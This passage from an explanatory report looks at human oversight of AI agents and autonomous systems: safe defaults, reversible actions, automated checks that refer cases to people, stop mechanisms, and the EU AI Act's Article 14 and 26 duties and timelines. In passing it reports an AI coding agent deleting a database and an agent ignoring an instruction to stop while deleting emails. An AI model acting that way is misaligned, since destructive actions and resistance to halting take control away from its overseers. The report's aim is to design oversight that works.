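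The default also has to be safe for everyone nearby. Waiting at a dark traffic signal was cautious for one Waymo car, but not for many at once. Aurora's policy of pulling over is better in this respect, if there is room.

Making an action reversible gives the supervisor more time to correct it. In the earlier drone example, the supervisor missed a 60-second deadline about 21 per cent of the time. With ten minutes to reverse the action, the same person would almost never be late, as long as they noticed the problem. When the coding agent deleted the database, a backup that it had no permission to delete would have given people time to recover the data. Storage and delayed deletion cost money, and they don't help with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a password to a stranger.

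An automatic check can reduce the number of decisions that reach a person. Suppose it flags 50 of the 1,000 proposed actions, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. If it blocks all 50, it stops 41 safe actions, and one dangerous action goes ahead. If it instead refers them to a person who does as well as the participants in Yan's experiment, only two or three safe actions will be blocked, but about 4.6 dangerous ones will go ahead.

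Referring the doubtful cases to a person reduces that person's decisions by 95 per cent. Nearly one in five of the requests they see is dangerous, instead of one in 100, so they have more reason to pay attention. But a person who approves too readily can undo some of the protection. Blocking the doubtful cases is safer for actions that could cause irreversible damage, where stopping a few dozen safe actions may be acceptable. In either case, no person looks at the dangerous action that the check missed.

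A fast halt, such as a stop button that works immediately, mainly shortens the last step of an intervention. Suppose a supervisor takes 60 seconds to notice a problem, 30 to understand it, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to act. Cutting the last step to one second reduces the total only from 120 seconds to 111. A fast halt helps much more if stopping is safe whatever the fault, because the supervisor can stop the system first and diagnose the problem later. The total then falls to about 61 seconds, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem.

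Many systems cannot safely stop without a plan. A vessel that switches off its thrusters beside an oil platform may drift into the platform, so its operators need a planned way to move it to safety. The stop mechanism must also work independently of the system it stops, because an agent may ignore an instruction to stop, as the agent deleting emails did.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

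The European Union's AI Act includes some of these remedies in its rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as of July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
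- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The list covers all four steps of an intervention, but it does not require anyone to measure whether a person can complete them in time. The article contains no workload test, no limit on how many systems one person may oversee and no minimum rate for catching faults. The word "effectively" still sets some limit, because a provider would find it hard to argue that oversight is effective if harm follows within seconds and the only safeguard is someone watching a screen.

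Awareness of over-reliance may be a weak safeguard on its own, since developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who had heard of problems with agents were no more careful than those who hadn't. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

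Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own resources, so the Act largely lets it decide how many supervisors to use. A provider could specify a limit in its instructions for use, which deployers have to follow.

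None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two starting dates:

| Date | High-risk systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI built into products that already have EU safety rules |

The Annex III uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

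A standard could make the requirement for effective oversight more specific. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate the law into technical specifications that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. DIN, the German standards body, has published its edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for over-reliance and cases where a person cannot intervene in real time. DIN accepted public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. The final wording will determine whether providers who follow the standard have to measure how well overseers perform under load.
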